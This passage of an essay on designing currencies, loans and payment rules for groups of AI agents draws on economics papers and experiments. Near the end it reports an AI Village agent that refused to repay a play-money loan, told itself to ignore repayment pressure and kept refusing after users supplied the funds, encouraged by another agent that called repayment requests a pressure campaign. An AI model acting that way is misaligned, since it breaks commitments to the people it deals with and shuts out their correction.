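Each agent's bid is fixed, but the bids of the surviving agents should still come to reflect what acting is worth. Agents that bid too much go bankrupt. Agents that bid too little get rich, and altered copies of them enter with slightly higher bids and outbid them. Qi and colleagues prove that this process works if the same situations keep recurring, payoffs stay stable and the system sometimes produces a nearly ideal agent by chance, though the last condition is difficult to meet on hard tasks.

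### How well it worked

The headline result comes from the best run, in which a population running on the small model Llama-3.1-8B rose from 15.9% to 57.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The population's mean was 43.9%, well below the 51.9% that a single agent on the same model scored with no limit on the length of its answers. Qi and colleagues also changed the economic settings on MATH and removed parts of the economy on a set of financial research questions.

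| Task | Version | Mean (%) | Best run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Single unrestricted agent | 51.9 | 51.9 |
| MATH | Original economy | 43.9 | 57.0 |
| MATH | Rent 10 times as high | 41.8 | 47.0 |
| MATH | Rewards one fifth as large | 39.0 | 44.0 |
| MATH | Rewards 4 times as large | 40.9 | 47.0 |
| Finance | Single agent with all the tools | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| Finance | Full economy | 52.5 | 65.0 |
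| Finance | No auctions | 48.0 | 58.5 |
| Finance | No copying of rich agents | 33.5 | 60.0 |
| Finance | No new agents based on failed ones | 26.0 | 40.0 |

The improvement on MATH is still large, considering that each agent could write only 64 to 256 tokens at a time. On the finance questions, the economy beat the single agent on average, even though each of its agents had only one of the four tools. But the auctions, in which agents bid for turns, seem to have contributed least. Removing them lowered the score by 4.5 points, which is about one question on a test of 20, whereas removing either source of new agents to replace bad ones lowered it by around 20 points or more.

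The economy also narrowly beat a single agent at designing hardware settings for an AI chip, with an average score of 39.3 against 43.1 (lower is better). It won more clearly at reducing the cost of moving data between cloud providers, where its average over three attempts was 673, compared with 930 for a program that evolves code with one agent and 999 for repeated attempts by a group of agents without the economy.

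Nobody has yet shown that these gains justify the extra computing. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) reports that the populations had 10 to 17 agents and that a comparison with single models on equal computing budgets is still planned.

In the system that Qi and colleagues tested, an agent decides whether to wake up and what to do next, but it can't raise or lower its bid. This differs from John's description, in which agents judge how well suited they are to a task and bid accordingly, like traders. Qi and colleagues did try letting the language model choose the bids, but fixed bids worked better. None of the agents has to choose between helping the group and keeping its coins. The results therefore show that selection can assemble a useful team, but not that self-interested agents will choose to cooperate when paid.

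The team's final test also runs with the economy switched off. Bids still decide which agents act, but there are no payments, rent or bankruptcies, so the scores don't show whether the agents would keep working well together in a running economy.

### Holland's bucket brigade and Baum's rules

The idea that each agent should pay the one before it is about forty years old. Holland (1985), in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, described programs made of many simple rules, each with a condition, an action and a "strength" that worked much like an account balance. Rules whose conditions held bid part of their strength to become active, and the winners paid their bids to the rules that had triggered them. Holland compared a rule to a middleman, who stays in business only if customers pay at least as much as suppliers charge. The method needs no record of which rule did what over a long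 sequence.

This method is slow because higher strength spreads back only one step each time a sequence succeeds. A rule that acts ten steps before the reward therefore needs about ten successes to benefit. Holland's remedy was a general rule that stays active throughout the sequence and passes the gain directly back to the start.

Holland also considered parasites, rules that trigger a customer without doing the work the customer needs. These usually fail, because the customer can't act and so pays nothing, while the parasite has already paid its own bid. But his system also allowed free-riding on group rewards. When a reward arrived, all the rules active at that moment shared it equally, so a rule could profit by being active at the right time even if its action made the result worse. The computer scientist Eric Baum thought better property rules could prevent this.

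Baum developed an economy of programs called Hayek, after the economist Friedrich Hayek. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) bases it on three rules: everything has an owner, all trades are voluntary, and whatever one agent pays, another receives. Hayek auctions the entire problem to one agent at a time, and only the owner can act on the problem, sell it or collect the reward. Under these rules, if agents accept only profitable trades, a new agent can make money only by increasing what the whole system earns from outside.

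One recorded solution, to a sliding-car puzzle called Rush Hour with a reward of 13, shows actual payments along a chain of agents. The winning bids were 6.7, 7.4, 9.2, 13.7 and 13.9. The first three owners each sold the puzzle for more than they had paid. The fourth won the last two auctions and finished the puzzle, but lost about 0.7 because it had bid more than the reward. It survived because it made money on other puzzles.

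Hayek's best result came in a block-stacking task that needs long sequences of moves. Its best run solved almost 90% of problems with stacks of 200 blocks, while competing methods managed stacks of at most 8 blocks. Hundreds of agents acted in turn, and the only reward came at the end.

This kind of ownership suits work that agents do one step at a time. Five agents working on a project at the same time can't each own all of it. The LessWrong forum post *price recursion is the rational theory of reward* suggests dividing the right to act into several separate goods, as in ordinary markets. That would let more than one agent act at once, but each good would still need a clear owner.

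### Coins earned for nothing

Baum and Durdanovic tested their rules by deliberately breaking them. When agents could obtain money without earning it from the task or from each other, they quickly learned to exploit this and stopped cooperating on the task. Programming errors caused the same failure more than once. Their system, Hayek, also charged agents for computing. If the charge exceeded about a hundred-thousandth of a unit per instruction, it drained money too fast and the population collapsed into agents that behaved almost at random. The system also depended on how ownership was assigned. It never solved problems of more than six blocks when each auction was decided by a lottery weighted by the bids instead of by the highest bid.

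Giving new agents outside money was one of the changes that destroyed cooperation. In the planner, executor and verifier chain, suppose the system adds a new verifier with 20 free coins. It wins its first auction and pays the executor slightly over 8, even if the executor's work is useless. The executor profits from coins that nobody earned, and it never has to improve as long as new verifiers keep arriving. In Hayek, a new agent's starting money comes out of its parent's balance, so agents that produce bad offspring lose money.

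Economy of Minds appears to break this rule. Each new agent gets a starting balance, and the published procedure doesn't deduct it from the parent's balance. The agents improved anyway, possibly because rent removes some of the added coins and a population cap limits how many agents enter. Still, a developer who copies the design should check whether agents are surviving on newcomers' starting balances.

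A well-meant bonus can create the same problem. If the developer adds 1 new coin to every sale between agents to encourage trade, two agents can keep selling each other useless fixes. Each fix costs 0.2 units, so each sale leaves the pair 0.8 ahead. Without the bonus, their payments to each other would cancel out and they would lose 0.2 per sale. Qi and colleagues similarly argue that a cartel can't get richer as a group by passing coins among its members, so bankruptcy eventually removes it if every part of the group loses money in its dealings with outsiders. If some part breaks even or better, the cartel can survive and may become a monopoly.

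### When an agent runs out

When an agent's balance reaches zero, it can stop working, as in the Energy Society, or the system can replace it. Hayek is stricter and removes an agent once its balance falls below its starting capital, unless it has living offspring. Any remaining money goes back to the agent's parent. Hayek also prevents overspending by limiting each bid to the agent's balance. Economy of Minds instead deletes an agent that goes bankrupt during a task, restores the other agents' balances and runs the task again.

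Replacing bankrupt agents is useful only if coins measure contribution, and in a public goods problem the agents with the most coins may be those that contribute least. Suppose the developer charges coins for computing, so that a fix costs the helper 3 coins, but the better output that results earns no coins. An agent that starts with 20 coins and helps without pay is bankrupt after seven fixes, while one that never helps still has all 20. If the system replaces the bankrupt agent with a copy of the richest, it gradually fills the group with free-riders.

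The levy of 0.5 coins per agent doesn't solve this. A payment can be large enough to persuade an agent to help but too small to keep it in the system. Counting its share of the improved output, the helper ends each fix 1 unit ahead, but its balance falls by 1 coin while the others' balances fall by 0.5. The payment has to be at least 2.4 coins for the helper's balance to fall no faster than theirs, and 3 for it to stop falling. Otherwise the developer needs to pay out each agent's share of the output in coins as well.

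### Converting coins into outside money

Inside one system, coins can buy computing time or priority on a shared tool. It is harder to decide whether agents should also be able to exchange them for dollars. Tomašev and colleagues call an agent economy permeable to the extent that it and the outside economy affect each other. They think a completely sealed economy would be useless, because agents also have to deal with people and ordinary businesses. They propose allowing some exchange between agent currencies and ordinary money, possibly with human oversight. A company could then buy a computing budget for its agents, or the agents could obtain a budget for actions in the real world.

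Letting agents convert coins into money makes mistakes in the payment rules more expensive. Suppose the developer pays 2 coins per fix without a test and each coin sells for a dollar. A thousand empty fixes would cost $2,000, and agents could submit them before anyone noticed. Tomašev and colleagues worry about the same combination of speed and real money on a larger scale, citing the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have made share prices collapse suddenly. They also mention early studies in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. If coins convert into money, this advantage goes to the people who can afford the best agents.

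A developer could let users buy coins but not sell them back. An error in the payment rules would then waste computing time, but nobody could cash out the proceeds. A developer that runs all the agents can easily enforce this rule. When many companies share a currency, the economy's permeability, or how easily value moves in and out of it, depends on all of them. Tomašev and colleagues point out that limiting permeability is itself a collective action problem. Each company may want the others to keep the economy sealed while its own agents trade with the outside.

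## Choosing how much currency to issue

After setting the payment rules, the developer has to decide how many coins to issue. If there are too few, agents that need help can't pay for it, and if there are too many, agents stop bothering to earn them. Most of the theory concerns help for one agent at a time, so suppose again that the faulty tool has a single owner. The helper loses 3 units by making a fix, the owner gains 10, and the price is 1 coin. Suppose also that nobody can exchange coins for output, so a coin is worth only the help it buys.

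### Why a worthless coin can buy help

An agent that gives up 3 units for a worthless coin comes out ahead only if another agent later gives up something for that coin. *The Technological Role of Fiat Money* (Kocherlakota, 1998) uses an example with three people to explain why that might happen. John has apples and wants bananas. Paul wants the apples but has no bananas, so he gives John money for them, and John uses it to buy bananas from George. To George, the money is evidence that John has already given something up for somebody else.

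If everyone could see a complete record of past gifts, George could give John bananas based on that record, and nobody would need money. Kocherlakota shows in three standard economic models that such a record lets people reach any outcome they can reach with money, without any new way to enforce promises. He concludes that money's only technological role is to keep records, an idea he summed up elsewhere as "money is memory".

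This conclusion weakens the case for an internal currency, because a developer usually has a complete log of who helped whom. In theory, letting all the agents read the log would work at least as well as issuing coins. But the log gets longer every round, and the agents would have to agree on how much help each entry earns, whereas a balance is a single number that any program can check.

A balance is also an incomplete record of how much an agent has helped. An agent that has given help ten times and bought it ten times has the same balance as one that has done neither. Coins that the developer handed out at the start are not evidence of help.

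### Experiments with people

Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2013), in *Money and trust among strangers*, tested whether coins affect how people treat anonymous partners who change over time. In each meeting, one person could help the other. Helping lowered the helper's payoff from 8 points to 2 and raised the other person's from 8 to 20. Everyone could see how often their group cooperated. Some groups also had coins, which nobody could redeem for anything. People in these groups could ask for a coin in return for help, but they could still help for free or refuse.

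In theory, the coins were unnecessary. *Cooperation among strangers with and without a monetary system* (Bigoni, Camera and Casari, 2020) shows that when people take turns giving and receiving help, a grim trigger can sustain full cooperation if δ is at least what the helper loses divided by what the recipient gains. Selling help for coins requires the same δ. If a fix takes 3 units from the helper and gives the recipient 10, the minimum δ is 0.3 with or without coins.

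The results in their review show a large difference all the same.

| Group size | Meetings with help, no coins (%) | Meetings with help, when the recipient had a coin (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.7 | 54.0 |
| 4 | 49.1 | 54.6 |
| 8 | 34.2 | 47.9 |
| 32 | 28.5 | 51.7 |

Without coins, cooperation fell steadily as groups grew, but with coins it stayed at about 50%. Pairs did worse with coins, probably because two people who meet every time can return each other's favours without them.

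The last column overstates how often people helped when coins were available, because it leaves out meetings in which the person who needed help had no coins. These made up 39.5% of meetings in groups of four. People gave very little free help once coins were available, and if they gave none in these meetings, the overall rate was only 33%, well below the rate without coins. A later experiment with groups of eight avoids this problem. People took turns giving and receiving help, and there was one coin for each person due to receive it. Over all meetings in the last of five games, people helped 71.9% of the time with coins and 47.1% without.

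Coins seem to have helped because they removed the need to punish the whole group. Someone who refuses to help doesn't get a coin, so they can't buy help later, while everyone else can keep trading. In groups of four, people who helped less than 40% of the time earned less with coins than without them, and those who helped more often earned more. Camera and colleagues also built an evolutionary model in which cooperation among people with different strategies collapses without coins but survives with them.

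Coins also made people more willing to join large groups. In a 2019 experiment, people chose between a fixed partner and a larger group of strangers that offered higher rewards. *A token of trust* (2019), a summary by the American Economic Association, reports that people without coins mostly stayed with their partners, even though they earned less.

The participants were students who had used money all their lives, and agents may not behave the same way. For example, the language-model agents that Krishnan and Imas tested never passed their IOUs on as money. But the habit of using money can't fully explain the human results, since people used the coins more as they gained experience with the game.

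### Requests, volunteers and thresholds

*Optimizing Scrip Systems*, by Kash, Friedman and Halpern, works out how many coins a developer should issue in a scrip system, a group whose members pay for one another's services in a currency made for the purpose. In each round, one agent chosen at random needs help. Every other agent that can help chooses whether to volunteer, and the system picks one of the volunteers at random. The requester pays that volunteer 1 coin. If the requester has no coin or nobody volunteers, the request fails.

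An agent in this model does nearly as well as it can by volunteering only while it holds fewer than k coins, which is called a threshold strategy. An agent with no coins risks being unable to buy help, so it has a strong reason to work. An agent with several coins won't spend an extra one until it has used up the others. It gives up 3 units now to earn that coin, while the 10 units the coin will buy may come much later and so count for less. The threshold k is the largest number of coins at which earning the last one is still worth the work.

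If all the agents have the same costs and the same threshold, the share of agents holding i coins settles near

λⁱ / (1 + λ + λ² + … + λᵏ)

where λ is whatever number gives the right average. Take ten agents with k = 5 and an average of 2 coins, or 20 coins altogether. Then λ is about 0.84, and the shares holding 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 coins are about 25%, 21%, 17%, 15%, 12% and 10%. On average, two or three of the ten agents can't pay for help, and one has enough coins to refuse work. About three quarters of requests succeed, as long as some volunteer can always do the job. (The formula is for large groups, so a group of ten will fluctuate around these figures.)

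With an average of 5 coins per agent, every agent soon holds exactly 5. They can all pay for help, but none will work, so every request fails.

### Why the system crashes

The ten agents would stop working long before the average reached 5, because the threshold falls as the developer adds coins. With more coins around, more agents have reached their thresholds and stopped volunteering, so an agent that runs out faces less competition for work. An agent can therefore keep a smaller reserve, so it lowers its threshold. More agents then stop volunteering, which makes coins even easier to earn and leads the others to lower their thresholds too.

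The size of this effect depends on how patient the agents are. The table applies the method of Kash and colleagues to the ten agents, assuming each agent values a benefit 1.25% less for every round it waits.

| Coins in total | Best threshold | Agents with no coin | Agents refusing work | Requests that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 49% | 1% | 51% |
| 20 | 5 | 25% | 10% | 75% |
| 25 | 4 | 11% | 31% | 89% |
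| 27 | 4 | 8% | 37% | 92% |
| 28 or more | 0 | any | 100% | 0% |

Each added coin up to the 27th helps because it leaves fewer agents unable to pay. With 28 coins, no threshold above zero is stable, and everyone stops working. Kash and colleagues call this a monetary crash and prove that every system of this kind has a crash point. The best supply is just below that point, but a small mistake there also does the most damage. A developer who doesn't know exactly how patient the agents are should therefore stay well below the estimated limit.

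Small groups of specialists gain less from extra coins. If each of the ten agents can do only one job in five, roughly 17% of requests have no able and willing helper when there are 20 coins, and 30% have none when there are 27. Going from 20 coins to 27 then raises the success rate by only about 2 percentage points instead of 17.

Bigoni and colleagues tested an oversupply with 48 students in groups of eight. They gave everyone 5 coins, ten times the earlier supply. In theory, this raised the δ needed to sustain the trade of help for coins from 0.375 to about 0.79, above the game's δ of 0.75. In the last game, people helped in only 14.6% of meetings, compared with 71.9% in groups with the right number of coins and 47.1% in groups with none. This suggests that a badly managed currency can be worse than no currency, although the experiment had only two sessions and also changed who held the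 coins at the start.

To restart the system after a crash, the developer has to withdraw coins, not add more, or raise the price. Charging 2 coins for a fix instead of 1 has the same effect as halving every balance. The agents may still not resume working after either change, because an agent has no reason to work if it expects nobody else to.

Changing the price is also a convenient way to handle growth. If the group doubles from ten agents to twenty, the newcomers can start with nothing and the developer can halve the price. Because newcomers start with nothing, agents have no reason to leave and rejoin to collect free coins. Kash and colleagues note that letting agents set prices would prevent crashes, because prices would rise with the supply, but could also lead to speculation, booms and busts.

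### The babysitting co-op

The Capitol Hill babysitting co-op in Washington, a group of parents who looked after one another's children, went through both a shortage and a surplus of coupons within a few years. By the early 1970s it had over 200 member families. Each coupon paid for half an hour of babysitting. New couples received 20 hours' worth of coupons and had to return the same amount when they left. Every member also paid 14 hours' worth a year towards running the co-op, which collected more coupons than it spent.

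As coupons became scarce, couples grew anxious to save them, so they went out less and offered to babysit more. But a couple could earn coupons only when another couple went out. The co-op tried requiring members to go out more often, which didn't work. It then started giving new couples 30 hours' worth of coupons while still asking for only 20 back. Couples felt able to spend again, and babysitting recovered.

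Under the new rule, every couple that joined and later left added 10 hours' worth of coupons to circulation, so the supply kept growing even when membership didn't. Eventually most couples had plenty of coupons, and those who wanted to go out couldn't find a sitter.

A developer who frequently starts and stops agents could easily make the same mistake. Suppose the ten-agent system gives each new agent 3 coins and takes back 2 when an agent stops. After eight replacements, the total rises from 20 coins to 28, which is enough to crash the system. Rules like the rent and bankruptcy in Economy of Minds also change the supply, so the developer has to count the coins they add and remove.

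### Agents that help for free and agents that hoard

The calculations so far assume that agents dislike work and want coins only to buy help. Kash and colleagues also consider altruists, which help whether or not anyone pays them. A few altruists benefit everyone else, because agents can get some help without spending a coin. But altruists also reduce the need to hold coins, so adding them has the same effect as adding money and can cause a crash. In one example, each agent can do 1% of jobs, and the helper loses a tenth as much from doing a job as the recipient gains. Once there are more than 1,145 altruists, no other agent has any reason to work, however large the system is.

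This could easily happen with language models, since some of them keep contributing no matter what the others do. If a developer adds a few such agents to a group that is close to its limit, the others may stop working. The remedy is to withdraw coins. These altruists will keep helping after a crash, but they may not be able to handle all the requests.

Hoarders, by contrast, keep working and collecting coins long after they have enough, which leaves fewer coins for everyone else. The developer can respond by issuing more. Hoarders also prevent a complete crash, because somebody always wants another coin. In the model, the developer should therefore keep adding coins without limit, but Kash and colleagues doubt that real hoarders would value coins that were so easy to get. Hoarding can also lower the quality of work. Volunteers for SETI@home, a project that used people's home computers to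 search for signs of alien life, sometimes returned fake results to climb its rankings.

### False identities and collusion

An agent can also pretend to be several agents by creating extra identities, called sybils. If newcomers receive free coins, each sybil brings its owner more money. Even without free coins, sybils raise the chance that the system will pick their owner for work.

Let R be the number of chances an agent gets to earn a coin for each request it makes. Over the long run, the share of its requests that it can pay for is

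(R − R^(k+1)) / (1 − R^(k+1))

or k/(k + 1) when R is exactly 1. With a threshold of 5, an agent can pay for 49% of its requests when R is 0.5, 83% when R is 1, and 98% when R is 2. One extra identity roughly doubles R, so it is very useful to an agent that struggles to find work and almost useless to one that already finds plenty. A small fee for each identity may therefore be enough to discourage sybils in a system with a good supply of coins.

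The developer should introduce the fee early, because each agent that creates sybils takes work from the others and gives them more reason to do the same. Sybils also lower the crash point. In one example, a system without sybils crashed at an average of between 10.25 and 10.5 coins. When a fifth of the agents had one sybil each, it had already crashed at 9.5. A developer who mistakes sybils for new agents and issues coins for them makes a crash even more likely. If the developer creates every agent, sybils should be easy to prevent. They are a bigger risk when agents can start copies of themselves or when other companies bring their own agents.

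Collusion is mostly harmless, at least when prices are fixed. Agents that pool their coins can buy help as long as any of them has money, so fewer requests fail. They also need to work less often, which leaves more work for everyone else. Kash and colleagues advise developers to allow collusion but issue fewer coins, since less competition for work can also cause a crash. Loans could provide much the same benefit without collusion.

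However, this conclusion depends on colluding agents doing their own work. If they can pass jobs to one another, each acts as a sybil for the rest. The model also assumes every completed job is good, so it doesn't cover agents that approve each other's useless fixes.

### The town where money stopped moving

In Regmi and colleagues' simulated Nepali town, agents earned wages, ran businesses and set prices. Money could enter or leave only through tourists and a government account, and the program tracked every rupee, so it was possible to see where new money went.

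When Regmi and colleagues increased tourist arrivals twelvefold, business revenue rose 4.62 times. About 1.5 times as many businesses made sales, and each took in about 3.07 times as much. Total wages rose by only 3%, which could easily have been chance, so wages fell from 90% of revenue to 20% and the extra money stayed with the businesses. Businesses changed the prices of only about 0.3% of the 3,981 items on their menus, whether there were many tourists or few.

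The cash grants of 5,000 rupees didn't clearly increase spending either. Agents that received them then spent an average of 2,096 rupees, compared with 1,896 for the others. The difference is 4% of the grant, and the true effect could be zero. People typically spend 20 to 50% of a windfall.

The cause is only partly clear. Agents could change prices, but they did so about 18 times in roughly 28,000 actions per run. Regmi and colleagues also designed the starting prices to be sticky, so they couldn't separate the effect of that choice from the agents' inaction. They suggest reminding business owners that they can raise wages when they are short of workers, but they didn't test this. The language model may also cause some of the hoarding. When they replaced the model, 62% more agents moved between the richer and poorer fifths of the population, although they tested the cash grant with only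 one model.

Issuing more coupons helped the babysitting co-op because couples had been saving them for fear of running short, and the extra coupons removed that fear. The town's agents kept almost everything they received, so a larger money supply would mostly have increased their balances. A developer can test whether extra money would make its agents spend more by giving coins to a few randomly chosen agents and comparing their spending with the others'. The town also suggests that developers can't rely on agents to adjust prices when the money supply is wrong.

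### What to watch while the system runs

The average number of coins per agent is the easiest figure to track, but it can mislead. The developer should leave out coins held by the system or by agents that have stopped, then divide the average by the current price, since 4 coins per agent at a price of 2 buy as much help as 2 coins at a price of 1.

The average is hard to interpret without knowing how many agents have no coins and how many refuse work they could do.

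| Agents with no coins | Agents refusing work | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many | Few | Too few coins, or hoarding | Add coins or lower the price, after checking for hoarders |
| Few | Many | Too many coins, or altruists | Withdraw coins or raise the price |
| Many | Many | A few agents get most of the work | Look for sybils and biased selection |
| Few | Few | None, if agents are also making requests | Leave the supply alone |

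Recording an agent's balance each time it refuses helps show whether the money supply is the cause. An agent that refuses with 5 coins may well have enough, but one that refuses with none has some other reason, and changing the money supply probably won't help. The recorded balances also help estimate the agents' thresholds. In the ten-agent example, the threshold falls from 5 to 4 when the developer increases the supply from 20 coins to 25. This drop is a useful warning because the system crashes at 28 coins.

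Concentration of wealth shows whether the coins are still circulating. If the ten agents share 20 coins and each stop working once they have 5, the richest can hold no more than a quarter of the total. An agent with 10 coins is therefore either hoarding or receiving coins in a way the developer didn't plan. In the Nepali town, the richest tenth of agents held 58% of the wealth after two weeks. In the only run that lasted 26 weeks, the richest tenth still held 51% at the end. The developer should track both the richest agents' share and their spending over time, because an unequal group can still function if its rich members keep buying help.

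## Adding loans and interest

An agent with no coins can still be good at its job. Suppose a helper must buy 3 coins' worth of computing before it can fix a tool. The tool's owner gains 10 units from the fix and pays 5 coins on delivery. (A coin is again worth 1 unit of output to the agent that holds it.) A helper with no coins can't start, so the group misses out on a net gain of 7 units. If another agent lends it 3 coins at 10% interest, the helper does the work, repays 3.3 coins and keeps 1.7. The lender gains 0.3 coins, and the owner's net gain is 5 units.

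In the scrip system where ten agents share 20 coins, about a quarter of the agents have no coins at any time, while a tenth have so many that they refuse work. Loans can move coins from the rich agents to the poor ones without raising the total. But an agent that free-rides because helping isn't worthwhile will still free-ride when it can borrow.

### When an agent will repay

Suppose an agent owes D, and the only penalty for default is permanent exclusion from the group. Let v be what membership is worth to the agent per round. The next round happens with probability δ, the one after with probability δ², and so on, so membership from the next round onwards is worth

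vδ + vδ² + vδ³ + … = vδ/(1 − δ)

An agent that looks only at its own payoff gives up D by repaying and gives up its membership by defaulting. It therefore repays when

D ≤ vδ/(1 − δ)

In the running example, each of the five agents gets 7 units per round when everyone helps, so v is 7. D includes interest, so the largest safe loan is smaller than D.

| δ | Largest sum due | Largest loan at 10% interest | Largest loan at 50% interest |
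|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 63 | 57.3 | 42 |
| 0.7 | 16.3 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 6.4 | 4.7 |

These limits are slightly too high. An agent that plans to default can also skip its help in the same round, which saves it another unit, so the limit is 62 at a δ of 0.9 and 6 at 0.5. When δ is 0.125, the earlier threshold for unpaid cooperation, the limit is zero, because the threat of exclusion is only just enough to keep the agent helping.

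The limit applies to the agent's total debt. If two lenders each lend it 57 coins without knowing about the other loan, it owes about 125 with interest and does better to default on both. Unpaid interest can also push a safe debt over the limit. For example, a loan of 40 coins that grows by 10% per round reaches about 64 after five rounds.

Exclusion also has to cover the project's output. Suppose a defaulter loses the right to borrow but keeps its share of what the others produce. If the others keep helping, the defaulter gets 8 units per round instead of 7, like any other free-rider in the group, so it is better off for having defaulted.

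### When a defaulter can keep the money

A borrower may need a loan only once. Suppose an agent borrows 10 coins to do a job that pays 15, and owes 11. If it repays, it keeps 4 coins and has to borrow again for the next job. If it defaults, it can spend 5 of the 15 coins and use the other 10 to pay for the next job itself. Losing access to loans then costs it nothing, however long the project lasts, because it keeps 5 coins from every job instead of 4.

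Bulow and Rogoff (1988), in *Sovereign Debt*, proved a general version of this for poor countries that borrow abroad. Any debt that rests on a reputation for repaying must peak at some point, after which the borrower pays out more than it receives. The borrower could then stop paying, invest the money instead, and end up richer and at least as well insured. Bulow and Rogoff concluded that lenders need a direct penalty, such as the power to obstruct the borrower's trade, and that the penalty's expected cost limits the debt.

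In a 1997 article in the Minneapolis Fed's *Quarterly Review*, Harold Cole and Patrick Kehoe agreed that the threat of losing credit can't support any debt by itself if a defaulter can still save. But a default may also damage a relationship that has nothing to do with loans, and in their model the threat of that damage can support large debts without any direct penalty. The other relationship has to provide lasting benefits, because if they eventually fade, the borrower will default at some point, and lenders who foresee this won't lend.

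The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Bulow and Rogoff also allowed that a default could trigger something like a trade war, whose cost would limit how large the debt could be. For an agent economy, both papers imply that the v in the repayment condition should include only what an agent would lose by leaving the group, such as its share of the output, and not the loans it could replace with its own savings. On a project with a known last round, even the share of the output eventually runs out.

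A low interest rate can remove the agent's reason to default. If the loan of 10 coins carried no interest, the agent would keep 5 coins per job whether it repaid or defaulted. *Bubbles and Self-Enforcing Debt* (Hellwig and Lorenzoni, 2009) shows in a fuller model that debt can survive when a defaulter loses only its access to future credit, as long as the interest rate is low enough.

A developer can also take the coins directly out of the borrower's balance, which a foreign bank cannot do. This doesn't work if the agent has already spent the coins, sold them for outside money or passed them to another agent.

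### Restarts, shutdowns and impatience

The repayment condition assumes that exclusion is permanent. An agent that can return immediately under a new identity loses nothing by defaulting, so nobody should lend to it without security. If it has to wait one round before returning, the limit at a δ of 0.9 is 6.3 coins instead of 63. The developer can restore some of the penalty by charging newcomers a fee, or by attaching debts to the company that runs the agent instead of the agent's name.

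An agent that expects to be shut down has a similar reason to default. Suppose the project continues with probability 0.9 each round, and the developer replaces a fifth of the agents at random after each round. An agent's chance of taking part in the next round is then 0.72, and its limit falls from 63 coins to 18. If the developer tells an agent that this round is its last, its limit is zero. A lender therefore needs to know how likely the borrower is to remain in the project, as well as how likely the project is to continue.

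Impatience works the same way. If an agent values each round 10% less than the one before, the relevant figure is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, and the limit is about 30. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) measured the patience of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o by finding the yearly interest rate that best explained each model's choices. The more patient models also tended to collude more when they set prices, as theory predicts, although three models are too few to establish much. These models are now old, and a yearly rate is hard to apply to agents that might play a hundred rounds in an afternoon. Even an agent that demanded 100% interest a year would value a coin tomorrow only about 0.2% less than a coin today. A developer would learn more by offering the agents a choice between coins now and more coins several rounds later.

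Some defaults have little to do with the factors above. In August 2026, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 refused to repay a loan on Manifold Markets, a prediction market that uses play money called mana. The agent was taking part in AI Village, a public experiment in which several models work on assigned tasks. The only detailed account is *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, by floomf2653, an observer who followed the agents' recorded reasoning.

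The day before the loan was due, the borrower was considering selling its positions at a loss to raise the money. Then somebody broke into its account and moved most of its mana. Another agent, which was responsible for the group's well-being, began describing requests for repayment as a coordinated pressure campaign. About half an hour later, the borrower added an instruction to its stored notes to ignore all pressure about the loan. Users sent it mana for the repayment, including one transfer of 5,000, but it still refused, saying that paying would "gut my balance and directly contradict my goal".

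floomf2653 blames the other agent's warnings, which is plausible from the order of events but hard to prove. The stated reason also suggests a simpler problem. If a developer tells an agent to maximise its balance, every repayment counts against its goal, unless it gives enough weight to what a default will cost it later.

### Setting the terms

The developer has to choose who lends, how much an agent can borrow, what collateral it must provide, how much interest it pays and what happens if it defaults.

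If agents lend their own spare coins, the number of coins stays the same. If the developer lends newly created coins, the supply rises until the borrowers repay. In the ten-agent scrip system, 8 extra coins were enough to cause a crash. (Agents in debt have an additional reason to work, which that calculation leaves out, so the true limit may be higher.)

Agents could also run banks. If a bank keeps a quarter of its deposits and lends out the rest, and the borrowers' spending comes back to it as new deposits, 20 coins can support balances of 80. *Interbank credit and the money manufacturing process* (Biondi and Zhou, 2019) models banks that create a new deposit whenever they make a loan. In the model, lending between banks can sometimes remove the upper limit on the money the system creates. A developer who allows banks should therefore cap total lending directly rather than rely on each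 bank's reserves to limit it.

The repayment condition sets a ceiling on each agent's credit limit. Since nobody knows v or δ exactly, the first limit should be far below the ceiling. Many lenders raise a borrower's limit after each repayment, but an agent could repay several small loans just to qualify for a large one and then default. This is worthwhile for the agent unless the highest limit it can reach is below the ceiling.

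Collateral is property that the borrower loses if it defaults. If the collateral is worth C to the borrower, the condition becomes D ≤ C + vδ/(1 − δ), so at a δ of 0.5, collateral worth 5 coins raises the limit from 7 to 12. Lending systems on blockchains (shared public ledgers) usually require collateral worth more than the loan. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) explains that an AI borrower must track interest and the collateral's price, and must add collateral or repay part of the debt before the system sells the collateral (liquidation). A bigger drawback for an internal economy is that an agent with no coins usually has no collateral either. It might pledge the payment for the job it is about to do, if the system can send that payment to the lender first.

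Interest has to compensate lenders for defaults. If one loan in ten fails and the lender recovers nothing from it, the other nine have to earn about 11% interest for the lender to break even. But a lender that raises its rate to cover losses can cause more defaults and may end up with less money. At a δ of 0.5, an agent that borrows 6 coins at 10% owes 6.6, which is below its limit of 7. At 20% it owes 7.2, and defaulting becomes the better choice.

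After a default, the developer can exclude the agent or deduct the debt from its future earnings. In the running example, the four remaining agents share each 10-unit improvement among themselves and still get 7 units each per round, so they can carry out a threat of exclusion without earning less. But the lender loses the whole debt and might prefer a smaller payment to none. If borrowers expect lenders to settle for less, the threat is weaker.

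Deductions keep the agent working only if they leave it a profit. A helper that earns 5 coins from a fix costing it 3 makes a profit of 2 coins. If the system deducts 2.5 coins from each payment, the helper loses half a coin on every fix, so it will stop working and the lender will get nothing more.

### Interest when the number of coins is fixed

People often argue that interest must cause defaults if the number of coins is fixed, because borrowers owe more coins than exist. For example, if one lender owns all 20 coins in a system and lends them at 10%, the borrowers owe 22 coins, with 11 due midway through the loan and 11 at the end.

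| | Lender buys 2 coins' worth of fixes | Lender buys nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers' coins after the loan | 20 | 20 |
| After the first payment of 11 | 9 | 9 |
| After the lender's purchases | 11 | 9 |
| Final payment of 11 | Paid in full | 2 coins short |

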